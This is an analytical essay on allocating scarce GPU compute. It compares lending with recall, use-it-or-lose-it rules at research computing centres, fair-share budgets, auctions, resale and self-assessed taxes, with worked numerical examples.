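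### Lending idle chips and taking them back

Reservations can leave a lot of capacity idle. Wang and colleagues studied a university cluster where 12 groups had fixed monthly quotas totalling 219 GPUs. Average GPU utilisation over one week was 19.8%, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than they typically took to run.

Defenders of reservations can reply that a holder can lend its chips and take them back when it needs them, without giving up its right to them. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway does this among its research teams. Each team has a reserved quota, and a shared queue can borrow whatever the teams leave unused. In the example given, Team A uses 64 of its 80 reserved GPUs, Team B uses 24 of its 40, and Team C uses none of its 32. The shared queue can borrow the 64 unused GPUs for experiments and other work that can stop at short notice.

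Suppose Team C now submits a job for 32 GPUs while the shared queue is using its share. Kueue, the open-source software that manages the quotas, stops jobs running on borrowed quota, starting with those of the lowest priority and, among equals, those that have run for the shortest time. Once it has freed enough quota, it admits Team C's job. The interrupted jobs return to the queue and later restart from their last checkpoint, a saved copy of their progress.

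Runway reports that this raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. The company did not publish the levels before and after, so it is hard to know how much other clusters would gain. Wang and colleagues also tested borrowing with recall. In simulations, their scheduler cut the average queueing delay by 46% compared with the best rival system. Borrowing accounts for only part of that gain, because the scheduler also predicted job lengths and let some jobs share a GPU.

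At Runway, recalling lent compute can take 20 to 30 minutes from the decision to interrupt borrowers to the start of the owner's job. That delay is tolerable before a training run of several weeks, but much too long for a service whose users expect an answer in seconds.

Runway, by contrast, lends some of its inference GPUs (those that run finished models for users) to researchers overnight, because demand for its products peaks at about nine in the morning, New York time, and can fall by more than half by the evening. Products and research use separate clusters, which prevents a faulty experiment from taking down the service. Because the clusters are separate, moving a node (a machine with several GPUs) between them takes 20 to 60 minutes, so Runway forecasts demand from the past week and moves nodes back before the morning peak. Researchers' interruptible jobs run on the borrowed nodes,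 while each team's reserved quota stays on nodes that never move. Dorsey and Kafonek report fewer GPUs in production and shorter waits for users, but give no figures for either.

Faster recall would make much more lending possible. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs that the Chinese company Ant Group uses for less popular models. If an idle model could return in 5 seconds, Ant could lend about 38% of the GPU time and still meet a loose standard for response times. If it took four minutes, Ant could lend less than 8%. These are upper limits, since the calculation assumes that borrowers always have work and can use any GPU that comes free. To bring idle models back quickly, Ant's system keeps them in the machine's ordinary memory. One large model returned from there in about 4 seconds.

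### Where lending fails

Large training runs are poorly suited to borrowed GPUs. A run using GPUs from three teams would have to stop whenever any of them wanted its chips back. Frequent recalls also disrupt small jobs. Shi and colleagues found that, with a one-minute threshold for calling a model idle, the owner would reclaim a typical GPU about 99 times a day, and half the idle periods would last about a minute or less. Most of the idle time was in periods of over an hour, so borrowers could still get a lot done, but only if they could save their progress or tolerate losing it, which interactive services cannot do.

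Security concerns rule out other loans. AWS lets a customer lend reserved servers to other teams in its own organisation, but not to outsiders. The borrowing teams pay for what they use, and the customer gets the servers back a few minutes after a two-minute warning. An AI company with an unreleased model on its machines would have good reason to refuse outsiders too. Ant's method would make the problem worse, because the owner's model stays in the machine's memory while the borrower's job runs. The company could erase the model before each loan, but then it would lose the ability to take its machines back quickly, which made lending attractive.

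Lending also depends on the holder's willingness to help the borrower. Anthropic asked Meta for capacity in 2026, and Meta debated the request before declining for now, according to the Wall Street Journal. There is no evidence that Meta's chips were idle, but a company that wanted to hold a rival back would have no reason to lend, even if lending were easier. Runway's software can lend a team's idle quota automatically because the company owns all the chips. A cloud company can lend out chips a customer has reserved only if the contract allows it. Microsoft reportedly withdraws idle chips from some customers who have no long contract.

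## The case for use-it-or-lose-it rules in computing

Microsoft reportedly takes back idle chips. This is a use condition, a rule under which a holder keeps a right only while using the resource to a stated degree. People who favour such rules argue that a team's only justification for keeping others off its 400 reserved GPUs is that it needs them for its work, so if the work isn't happening, the team should lose at least some of them. Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the team's research is better than another's.

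Supporters also argue that a fixed rule takes little staff time to run. Operators of British research machines told Zachariadis and colleagues that allocation reviews take roughly 60 to 100 person-hours. A centre that already records every job can compare planned with actual use automatically.

How much an unused right harms other people depends on the kind of right. Most research centres give a project an allocation, a number of hours to use over a year or so, rather than particular GPUs. If the project submits no jobs, the scheduler runs someone else's. Unused allocations still harm other projects, because a committee can't safely award the same hours twice, and because projects that save their hours for the last few months all end up in the queue together.

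NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* shows that computing awards can be a poor match for projects' needs. On 1 April 2024, before that year's first cuts, 7.3% of projects at NERSC, which runs the Perlmutter supercomputer for the US Department of Energy, had already used at least 90% of their GPU award. Only 27% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year. By October, 23.9% had used at least 90% and 39.7% were on pace to do so by year's end. NERSC moves time from projects that are behind to a reserve for others, which it says shortens queues late in the year.

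A job that holds GPUs without using them wastes capacity more directly than promised GPU time that goes unused. Rules that take effect over months mostly recover that promised time, and only rules that act within hours recover idle machines.

### Rules that work over months

The slowest rules take effect when a project applies again. Zachariadis and colleagues learned in interviews that IRIS, which supplies computing to British physics and astronomy projects, considers past under-use and over-use when making new awards. Between February and June 2026, they held long sessions with seven organisations, including IRIS, DiRAC and the government department responsible for public compute. They wrote up each session, raised open questions in later ones, and treated a claim as robust only if organisations with different incentives made it. They also surveyed ten people, six who run or support facilities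 and four from funders and institutions. The study is therefore a good source on how operators intend the rules to work, but a weak one on how researchers experience them.

Sigma2, Norway's national computing service, acts a little sooner. According to its *Reporting of underusage*, staff may ask a project that is well behind on its usage for a new estimate of its needs. If the project doesn't answer by the deadline, Sigma2 adjusts the allocation to match past use. Unexplained under-use can also reduce the project's next award.

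Other centres cut allocations on set dates. The US Department of Energy allocates time on its largest machines through the INCITE and ALCC programmes. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, publishes the INCITE rule, and the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* gives the ALCC rule. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, has a six-month rule, which LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) applies to the LUMI machine in Finland. All three rules depend on the share of its allocation that a project has used.

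| Programme | Check | Share used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 1 May | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% of the unused balance |
| | | Under 10% | Up to 30% of the unused balance |
| | 1 September | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% of the unused balance |
| | | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% of the unused balance |
| | | Under 10% | Up to 75% of the unused balance |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% of the unused balance |
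| | | Under 10% | 25% of the unused balance |
| | 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% of the unused balance |
| | | Under 25% | 50% of the unused balance |
| EuroHPC, on LUMI | Six months after the start | 40% or less | 40% of the whole allocation |

INCITE's thresholds are lenient. Allocations run for a calendar year, so a project that used its core-hours at a steady pace would have used a third by 1 May and two-thirds by 1 September. In OLCF's example, a project that has used only 50,000 of its 1,000,000 core-hours on 1 May loses 30% of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000.

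Argonne National Laboratory, the other INCITE site, uses the same figures but treats them as maximums. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* leaves each decision to a discussion with the project's leaders. This is easier on projects with a good excuse, but it saves less staff time than a fixed rule.

ALCC sends project leaders their usage figures two weeks before a cut, and they can request an exemption in writing a week before. The programme has become stricter since the 2024 allocation year, when the DOE Office of Science scheduled only one cut, in January 2025, with the thresholds and percentages that now apply in November. The programme now also makes a harsher cut in March.

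On LUMI, a couple of percentage points in usage can decide whether a project loses 40% of its allocation. A project that has used 41% after six months keeps the other 59%, while one that has used 39% has its total cut to 60%, which leaves it 21% for the rest of its term. Projects get at least a month's notice before the cut. According to LUMI's *Resource cutter postponed by 1 month*, those that have used less than 20% after three months get a first warning. The policy has no formal appeal, but LUMI encourages projects to say early if they can't use their hours.

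### Quarterly rules

DiRAC, the British computing service for physicists and astronomers, gives its projects hours for each quarter, and unused hours expire when the quarter ends. Zachariadis and colleagues report that DiRAC regards 85–90% utilisation as an economic necessity. It emails large projects that use less than 80% of a quarter's hours, and small projects that use less than 50%, to ask why.

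DiRAC's hours expire on a schedule, but people judge whether a project is to blame for not using them. Under UKRI's *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee Facility Time Opportunity (RAC19)* (2026), the guidance for the application round that closed in September, DiRAC refers a project to its funding council if, for two quarters in a row, the project has no valid reason for unused hours or doesn't reply. The council may then ask whether the project wants to give up part of its remaining allocation. Later applications also get lower marks. Valid reasons include technical problems, illness, bereavement and caring responsibilities.

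The American energy laboratory NLR, formerly NREL, uses a formula instead. After each of the first three quarters, it compares what a project has used so far with what the project planned to have used by then. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* sets out the scale:

| Share of planned use to date | Share of planned hours to date that NLR removes |
|---|---|
| Over 70% | None |
| 55% to 70% | 20% |
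| 40% to 55% | 35% |
| 20% to 40% | 55% |
| Under 20% | 80% |

NLR illustrates this with two projects, "Renewables" and "Efficiency". Each has 100,000 allocation units for the year and uses 9,000 in the first quarter, 20,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third. Renewables planned to use 25,000 every quarter. Efficiency planned to use 10,000 in the first quarter, for development work, and 30,000 in each later quarter.

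| End of quarter | Used to date, each project | Renewables: planned to date | Renewables: share used | Efficiency: planned to date | Efficiency: share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 29,000 | 50,000 | 58% | 40,000 | 72.5% |
| 3 | 54,000 | 75,000 | 72% | 70,000 | 77% |

After the first quarter Renewables is at 36%, so NLR removes 55% of 25,000, or 13,750 units. After the second it is at 58%, so the total removed should be 20% of 50,000, or 10,000. NLR has already taken more than that, so it takes nothing further and returns nothing. After the third quarter Renewables is above 70%, so it loses nothing more. It starts the last quarter with 100,000 − 54,000 − 13,750 = 32,250 units. (NLR's page gives 33,500 because its last step subtracts 12,500 instead of the 13,750 calculated earlier.) Efficiency never falls below 70%, so it loses nothing and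 starts the last quarter with 46,000.

The two projects did the same amount of computing at the same time. They lost different amounts because Renewables had promised to use more in the first quarter, so NLR's rule penalizes a bad forecast more than low use. Renewables can still do the 25,000 units it planned for the last quarter, but it can make up only 7,250 of the 21,000 units by which it has fallen behind.

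A cautious project could avoid losing hours by planning to use very few in the early months. Hours planned for the last quarter are never at risk, because NLR makes its final check before that quarter starts. If every project did this, the rule would cause the late rush it is meant to prevent. NERSC also lets projects choose their own schedules, but if their combined plans put too many hours in one quarter, it discusses this with users and programme managers early in the year.

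NERSC's formula for 2024 removed half the difference between planned and actual use, with no steps. On the figures above, Renewables would have lost 8,000 units after the first quarter and Efficiency 500. Whether a formula has steps affects the temptation to run pointless jobs. Under NLR's scale, Renewables could have kept 5,000 more units at the first check by using about 1,000 on such jobs, enough to lift its use just above 40%. Under NERSC's formula, each hour used this way saves only half an hour from removal, so the project always loses by it. At DiRAC the hours are about to expire anyway, so a project loses nothing by using them on pointless jobs.

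EMSL, a US laboratory that runs its own cluster, has perhaps the gentlest use-it-or-lose-it rule. According to EMSL's *Lack of Use*, unused time expires in blocks, quarterly for large allocations and half-yearly for small ones, but expiry never cuts a project's balance below what a steady user would have left. A project that uses no time in the first six months of a one-year allocation still has half of it.

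### Rules that work within hours

Rules on this timescale apply to machines that someone currently holds. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that Microsoft can revoke a customer's access if servers stand idle for a few hours. The magazine doesn't specify the number of hours, how idleness is measured or any means of appeal. Microsoft would usually be paid whether or not the customer used the servers, so it presumably wants the chips for its own teams and its largest customers. If so, the rule doesn't help the start-ups at the back of the queue.

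The University of Florida's HiPerGator cluster automatically ends a job if any of its GPUs stays at 0% utilisation for an hour, according to UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*. This rule measures activity on the chip, whereas the quarterly rules count hours charged to a project. If a job held 400 GPUs and used only 100, a centre that charges for occupancy would record full use, but Florida's system would end the job within about an hour.

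The penalty is small, since the user can resubmit the job and loses only unsaved work and a place in the queue. Users can't appeal, but staff offer to help them reorganise their work. Staff advise splitting a program that needs a GPU only part of the time into a chain of jobs, some with GPUs and some without, and closing interactive sessions when stepping away. The university doesn't yet end jobs on its L4 GPUs. It suspends users who run fake workloads to get round the rule.

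Florida's rule fits ordinary research jobs better than large training runs. A run that keeps its spare GPUs inside the job would break it.

Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, tries persuasion instead. Its staff monitor the hardware, send researchers monthly reports and warnings about waste, and coach them one to one to make their jobs more efficient. The institute describes no penalty. Persuasion avoids ending jobs that were paused for a good reason, but it relies on researchers caring about colleagues waiting in the queue.

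### A programme with spare chips

India's national programme, which rents GPUs to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates, seems to have no rule requiring recipients to use the GPUs they are allocated. Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that the programme allocates GPUs based on eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, with further review for large requests. One consultant complained to Singh about a seven-day cap on leases, which makes it risky to start a long fine-tuning run. Such a cap limits how long anyone can hold idle chips, but it applies equally to those who are using theirs.

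A forfeiture rule would probably achieve little in India's programme at present, because thousands of GPUs are already free. In February 2026 the programme had just over 300 users and about 40,000 GPUs, of which 15,114 were in use, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). The institution suspects that bureaucratic hurdles delay access. If so, taking GPUs from one user would not help another who is still waiting for approval. A senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* said uptake was too low, and the government agreed to let suppliers sell capacity abroad.

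### How much the rules recover

There is very little before-and-after evidence. Florida's computing staff say their policy has helped reduce queue times and improve throughput, but they give no figures. None of the other centres seems to have published average waits, idle rates or recovered hours from before and after it adopted a rule. The gains could be large in principle. Exame cites a report by the software company Cast AI that 95% of the GPU capacity at thousands of organisations was idle, though Cast AI sells tools for cutting cloud costs, so it has an interest in reporting a high number.

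NERSC has the longest record with such rules. Verdier (2005), in *redistribution of underutilized allocations June 7*, told users that projects below 25% use would lose a quarter of their unused balance and those below 10% would lose half. In April 2024, only 27% of projects were on pace. The threat of losing time evidently hasn't taught most research groups to forecast well, so a use condition probably won't produce accurate requests at other centres either. The rule is still useful because the hours it recovers can go to projects that have run out, and the mismatch between requests and use might be worse without it.

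Outsiders can't easily get the data. Zachariadis and colleagues asked British operators for anonymised job records, but none could release any on workable terms during the project. LUMI may eventually offer a cleaner comparison. Its rule covers only allocations made since 1 October 2025, so its staff could compare those with earlier ones.

### Objections from research practice

Research groups rarely use computing at an even rate. A group may spend months writing code and then need most of its hours in a few weeks. Letting groups choose their own schedules largely solves this, as Efficiency's plan shows, provided they know in advance when those weeks will come. DiRAC also accepts uneven plans if the applicant justifies them, but it doesn't guarantee that it can accommodate them.

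Hiring is harder to predict. Suppose a group wins an allocation and the researcher who will use it arrives four months late. On LUMI, that person would have two months to spend more than 40% of the allocation or lose 40% of it. NERSC exempts new projects from cuts for their first 60 days, which would cover half the delay. DiRAC applicants can request a later start, but only in the application, before they know the researcher will be late. EMSL's rule works best here, because the group would lose at most the hours for the months it missed.

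Newcomers often can't forecast their usage because they have never run their programs on a large machine. NERSC exempts exploratory and educational projects, and DiRAC's lower threshold for small projects has a similar effect. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that British facilities adopt graduated penalties with a right of appeal, and a grace period or a practice area for new users. These concessions seem worth making, since small projects hold so few hours that a centre gains little by cutting their allocations. Exemptions for large projects take more work, because someone must judge each request. In 2024 NERSC limited this work by accepting requests only for the year's first cut and requiring them at least a week in advance.

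The centre can also be at fault when allocations go unused. When a system upgrade and file-system problems disrupted LUMI, its operators postponed the cuts by a month. A fully automatic rule would have penalised users for the disruption.

A more awkward objection is that low use can be a sign of good work. Austregesilo (2025), in *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, told a physics collaboration that it had used only 86,000 of the 200,000 hours NERSC awarded it for 2025. Colleagues had improved its software early in the year, so the same work took far fewer hours. For 2026 the group got 50,000 hours, much less than it had asked for. Austregesilo guessed that low use was part of the reason, but thought 50,000 would nearly suffice. Still, such a group learns that it would have been safer to leave its software slow. Counting hours more accurately wouldn't help, because hours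 are a poor measure of the science. One facility director similarly told Zachariadis and colleagues that the amount of science correlates poorly with the units a project uses.

Voluntary return would suit such a group well, because it could hand back hours it no longer needed and the centre could agree not to hold the low use against it. DiRAC has tried this on its machines at Durham. Basden explains in *Optimising RAC and system usage* that, halfway through a quarter, staff contacted projects heading for heavy under-use and offered not to count any returned hours against them. Most project leaders ignored the offer and went on to under-use their allocations, but a few returned time, and Basden considers the trial successful enough that other DiRAC sites may adopt it.

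The weak response isn't surprising, since there is a small chance that project leaders will need the hours later, and at first they risk only an email by doing nothing. Returns would probably rise if the penalty for not responding came sooner, or if projects got something in exchange, such as a better claim on hours later in the year. Basden also describes a planned trial that would let projects carry half their unused hours into the next quarter, to avoid the end-of-quarter rush and the needless jobs it brings. UKRI's guidance for the 2026 round still allows no carry-over.

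None of these concessions helps a team that deliberately keeps chips idle for emergencies. A yearly or quarterly rule might not affect the trading team in Amazon's example, because its average use is respectable, but a rule that acts within hours would take away the spare capacity the team most wanted to keep. An administrator could grant an exemption, but every other cautious team would then ask for one, and the administrator would have to judge whose emergencies were real.

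## The case for budgets, bids and resale

An administrator could charge for idle chips instead of judging whose emergencies are real. A team that wanted 300 GPUs on standby would pay for them from a budget it could spend on other things, and would release them once the standby was worth less to the team than the charge. Supporters of budgets and prices say the main advantage over use conditions is that nobody has to check whether a holder's use is genuine.

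Users have cheated such checks before. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs whose users could guarantee high utilisation. The users soon padded their programs with infinite loops. If the company had charged for the machines, users would have gained nothing from the padding, because they would have paid as much for a machine running a loop as for an idle one.

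### Charging for what a team holds

The simplest version is a flat price. Every job on one cluster costs $0.90 per GPU-hour of elapsed time, according to the University of Washington's *Scheduling Jobs*, so idle chips cost the same as busy ones. At that rate, a team that held 400 GPUs and used 100 would pay $8,640 a day, including $6,480 for the idle 300.

Zachariadis and colleagues complain that charging for occupancy rewards excessive requests. The complaint is fair for centres where projects get their hours free and lose any left at the end of the year, because a project has no better use for them. But if a centre charged only for computation, a team could hold an idle GPU for free. Charging for occupancy should work as long as a team can spend what it saves on something else.

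The charge also has to cover all the resources a job keeps others from using. Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York State, counts all the hardware a job occupies against its user's fair share. Otherwise, a user could keep their recorded usage low by requesting a GPU with no CPU cores.

A flat price can easily be wrong. If it is too low, the queue remains, and if it is too high, machines stand idle. In an auction, users' bids set the price.

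### Auctions with play money

The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an early auction in *A futures market in computer time* (1968). Users bid play money for time on a PDP-1, a computer from around 1960, and those with more important projects received more of it. The price rose and fell with demand, which avoided the swings in use that monthly schemes often produce, like the rush at the end of DiRAC's quarters. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) reports that users gradually learned how to bid.

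Any advance booking system has to deal with no-shows. Charging auction winners even if they don't show up makes careless booking expensive, but the machine still sits idle unless someone else may take over after a few minutes. A partial refund for early cancellation would help more, because the organiser could then auction the hour again. A full refund up to the last minute would let people book carelessly at no cost.

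Google tried auctions on a much larger scale in the late 2000s. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six trials in which engineering teams used "budget dollars" to trade quotas of processing, memory and disk space. A team that wanted resources submitted a list of bundles, any one of which it would accept, and the most it would pay. For example, it might ask for 200 processors with matching memory in either of two clusters. A team with spare resources submitted the lowest price it would accept.

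Software then ran a clock auction. It set a price for each resource, worked out which bundle each team would choose at those prices, and raised the price of anything in short supply. It repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply anywhere. All winners paid the same price per unit.

Suppose the team with 400 reserved GPUs offers its 300 idle ones for a week and would accept 3 credits for each. Team B wants 200 and would pay up to 8 credits each, Team C wants 200 at up to 5, and Team D wants 100 at up to 7. At a starting price of 4, the three teams want 500 GPUs in total. The price rises to just above 5, where C drops out and demand matches supply. B pays about 1,000 credits and D about 500, so the seller receives about 1,500. If the seller had kept its idle GPUs, nobody would have fined it, but it would have given up those 1,500 credits.

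Google set its starting prices according to how busy each cluster was:

starting price = cost × φ(x)

Here x is the cluster's utilisation, from 0 to 1, and φ is a function that rises with it. Google's examples include φ(x) = e^(2(x − 0.5)) and φ(x) = 1/(1.5 − x), which give these multiples of cost:

| Utilisation | e^(2(x − 0.5)) | 1/(1.5 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
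| 80% | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 2.66 | 1.96 |

Under both formulas, a team saves much more by moving from a nearly full cluster to one that is 80% full than by moving between two lightly used ones. Google needed to know how busy each cluster was, but not whether each team's work was useful.

Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most sales were of resources in overused ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were. Moving a service takes engineering work, and each team knew better than the company how much work its own move would take.

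Teams also got better at judging prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.09%. The share of trades that went through was 59%, then 88%, then 50%, with no clear trend.

Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilisation, but they were assessing their own system and give no before-and-after figures. They also noticed teams profiting from price differences between successive auctions, which led Google to design a more robust budgeting process, partly to discourage hoarding.

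Bids in this method are all or nothing, so if 300 GPUs are for sale and the only bidder needs 500, the 300 go unsold. The auction also stops at the first set of prices that works, which may not be the best one. These weaknesses are probably acceptable when about 100 teams trade small amounts in many places, as at Google, but riskier when a few teams each want half a cluster.

### Credits that work on several machines

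The American programme ACCESS lets researchers choose between machines without an auction. They exchange credits for time on each machine at rates based on benchmarks. If one machine does a calculation twice as fast as another, an hour on it should take about twice as many credits. The rates reflect speed rather than demand, so an hour on a crowded machine takes no more credits than an hour on an equally fast one that is nearly empty.

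This could cause trouble when users are free to move. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a group of separately run machines that accept one another's jobs. Without coordination, the average delay could fall while work piled up on whichever machine received the extra jobs. They compare this to road traffic, where the whole network can slow down if each driver picks the fastest route. They recommend rules for placing jobs. Prices like Google's would also help by making the crowded machine more expensive.

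The same simulations also give a reason to doubt that elaborate markets are worth the effort. Simple scheduling rules, once tuned, came close to a benchmark that had full information about every job. If that is true of real clusters, a market can't gain much by reordering the same jobs. To gain more, it would have to change what people ask for, as Google's auctions did when they led teams to move.

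### Time budgets at Ai2

Ai2, where requests far exceed the supply of GPUs, used to rank jobs by priority. Eventually every scheduled job ran at HIGH priority, and jobs at lower levels got no GPU time. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper in favour of computing markets, explains why this tends to happen: users have a strong incentive to ask for the highest weight. Having administrators set the weights instead takes a lot of their time and leads to mistakes.

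The old scheduler also let each team protect jobs from pre-emption on a limited number of GPUs and run interruptible jobs on any others that were idle. Under these rules, some researchers began holding GPUs with empty jobs, and on-call engineers spent most of their support time negotiating the shutdown of protected jobs on machines that needed maintenance.

Ai2 first tightened control over priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs, which stood idle between experiments. It now sees the episode as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person takes too much of a shared resource because others bear the consequences. The classic solution is private ownership, but Ai2 wanted to give teams an owner's incentive to use GPUs well without tying particular chips to particular teams.

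Its new scheduler, which it described in October 2026, therefore gives each research effort a share of GPU time. Leaders set the shares in advance according to the likely impact of the work, and managers divide them among their projects and researchers. Nobody can predict exactly when an experiment will need GPUs, because that depends on the results of earlier experiments, but leaders can decide beforehand, as a matter of strategy, how much a line of research matters.

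Fair-share scheduling turns these budgets into an order for the queue. One formula available in the Slurm scheduler is:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is a team's budgeted share of the machine, and U is its share of recent use. Suppose a language team has a budget of 50% but has recently used 60%, while a robotics team has a budget of 20% and has used 10%. The language team's score is 2^(−1.2), or 0.44, and the robotics team's is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so the robotics team goes first despite its smaller budget.

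Nvidia, which offers a similar feature, says that without a record of past use, one team can run job after job while another with the same entitlement waits indefinitely. In Nvidia's version, past use affects only capacity beyond a team's guaranteed quota. Past use also counts for less over time. On the Triton cluster at Aalto University in Finland, its weight halves every 14 days, according to Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters*.

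A team can't save up a fair-share budget the way it can save money. If it ran nothing for two months, it would return with a score close to 1, the highest possible, but not with two months' worth of GPU time. This stops teams from hoarding credits, but it also makes the reward for staying off the machine brief.

Ai2 combines the budgets with time-slicing, in which a job runs for a limited period and may then have to make way for another. A parked job therefore uses up its owner's budget and can't hold chips indefinitely. But researchers parked jobs because they couldn't otherwise get a few GPUs quickly when something broke. If they still can't, they will look for another way to hold GPUs, so the wait for small, urgent jobs would be a good test of the new scheduler.

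Ai2 reports that budgeting changed when staff debate how much GPU time a project deserves. They used to do so case by case, while running the cluster, and now do so when leaders set the budgets.

### Selling what is left over

Budgets work inside one organisation. A company that rents chips under a contract it can't cancel needs a different incentive to give up spare ones, because it owes the rent whether or not it uses them. Suppose it pays $5 an hour for each of 400 GPUs. Giving up 300 of them would save it nothing. But if it may sublet those 300 for $4 an hour each, leaving them idle costs it $28,800 a day in lost income. It will then keep only the chips that are worth more than $4 an hour to it as a reserve.

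Some holders already resell compute, but a cautious holder that sublets its chips without the right to recall them loses the reserve it wanted. It could keep that right, but the low prices for Nebius's interruptible machines suggest it would then earn less. When one company owns all the chips, it may not need prices if it lends them automatically, as Kafonek and Dorsey describe at Runway.

Subsidised compute is poorly suited to resale on the open market. The University of Washington charges $0.90 per GPU-hour, while the cheapest chip on Nebius's spot market averaged $1.34 in the 30 days to 6 December. If researchers could resell their time near that price, they would have a reason to request more than they needed. A university could let projects trade hours among themselves for credits usable only there, but a project with a generous award could still profit from the trades.

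Resale does little about a company that holds chips to keep them from a rival, because that company can refuse to sell.

### A tax on the holder's own price

*Radical Markets* (2018), by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes a tax under which the holder of an asset names a price for it, pays a percentage of that price in tax, and must sell to anyone who offers the price. Holders can discourage buyers by naming a high price, but they then pay more tax, and if they name a low price to save tax, they may have to sell the asset for less than it is worth to them.

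Suppose a team has the right to 300 GPUs for the next three months and values them at 100,000 credits as a reserve. There is one possible buyer, whose own valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200,000. The team names a price p and pays tax on it at the rate t, whether or not the buyer takes the block. The chance of a sale is 1 − p/200,000, so the team's expected gain is:

p × (1 − p/200,000) + 100,000 × p/200,000 − t × p

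The first part is the income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the block, and the third is the tax. The gain is greatest when p = 150,000 − 100,000 × t.

| Tax rate for the period | Price the team names | Chance of a sale | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150,000 | 25% | 0 |
| 25% | 125,000 | 37.5% | 31,250 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 75% | 75,000 | 62.5% | 56,250 |

Without a tax, the team asks for 150,000, so a buyer who values the block at 130,000 doesn't buy it, even though it is worth more to that buyer than to the team. With a 50% tax, the team names its true value. In general, the holder does this when the tax rate equals the chance that someone would buy at the true value. With a 75% tax, the team names a price below its true value and may lose the block to someone who values it less than the team does.

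The tax would make blocking expensive. A company that wanted to keep 300 GPUs from a rival would have to name a price above what the rival would pay, and then pay tax on it. But the same rule would threaten ordinary work. A team halfway through a training run would have to name a price that covered the loss of the run, and a rich rival might pay it to stop the run. Posner and Weyl favour a rate below the one that would lead holders to name their true price, so that holders still have a reason to invest in what they hold. For compute, it would also make sense to allow forced sales only between runs. The tax has rarely been used in practice, so it is hard to say how holders would behave.

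### Whether the rich always win

When bids are in dollars, chips go to whoever can pay most, and few outside evaluators could outbid an AI company. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found in September 2026 used about 130 billion output tokens. An outside estimate is that this would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars at list prices. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report the estimate in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and ask whether the best researcher will become the one with the largest computing budget.

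Play money avoids this, because the organiser decides how much each bidder starts with. The best-known example is Feeding America, which distributes donated food to more than 200 American food banks. Until 2005 it offered each load to the food bank at the head of a queue, even if that food bank already had plenty of the same food. It then switched to auctions in which food banks bid with play money.

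Each food bank receives play money, called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. It can bid for loads of food twice a day, and the highest sealed bid wins. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Food banks can save shares for loads they want more, and small food banks can also buy on credit.

The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the auctions, found that small food banks obtained 72% more food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimated that the switch to auctions raised the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year. The food's value to each food bank was inferred from bids, so the exact figure is less certain than the changes in who got what. The results for small food banks are still good evidence that an auction need not favour large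 bidders.

Real money has the advantage over shares and credits that it can pay for new machines, though credits can still show a university which of its clusters is most crowded. *Incentive Engineering*, a 1988 paper on markets inside computer systems, argues that in an open system with real currency, the average price of processor time should follow the cost of adding processors, because owners profit from adding machines whenever the price exceeds that cost.

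Feeding America's food banks also have many chances to buy. A food bank that loses today's cereal can bid for pasta tomorrow, but an evaluator may need compute in one particular week before a model's release. Suppose two teams have 1,000 credits each, and both need the same 400 GPUs that week. One wants to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, while the other wants to finish a paper sooner. If neither has another use for its credits, both will bid all 1,000 and tie. Bids in play money show how much a team wants one thing compared with the other things it could buy, but they don't show whose work matters more.

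The organiser could give the first team more credits, but that means judging its purpose. Sutherland's auction relied on such judgements to give more important projects more money, and Ai2's scheduler also relies on them. Stokely and colleagues don't say how Google divided its budget dollars among teams. Empire AI limits the damage from a bad division by capping each university at 96 of its cluster's 192 GPUs. The cap protects small users but can leave half the cluster idle when only one university has work to run.

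Budgets don't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Ai2's researchers had good reason to mark every job HIGH, and project leaders have much the same reason to promise a large impact when budgets are due. But budgets, unlike priority labels, come out of a fixed total, so a larger share for one project means a smaller share for another, which gives somebody a reason to challenge the claim. The people who set the budgets may also undervalue some of the work. If an AI company's executives give its safety researchers 5% of the credits, an auction can help them spend it well, but it can't show whether 5% was enough.

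## The case for ranking users by purpose

Deciding that 5% means judging how much safety research matters compared with everything else the company could do with its chips. Supporters of ranking by purpose think such judgements are unavoidable, and that people should make them openly instead of leaving them to prices or queue order.

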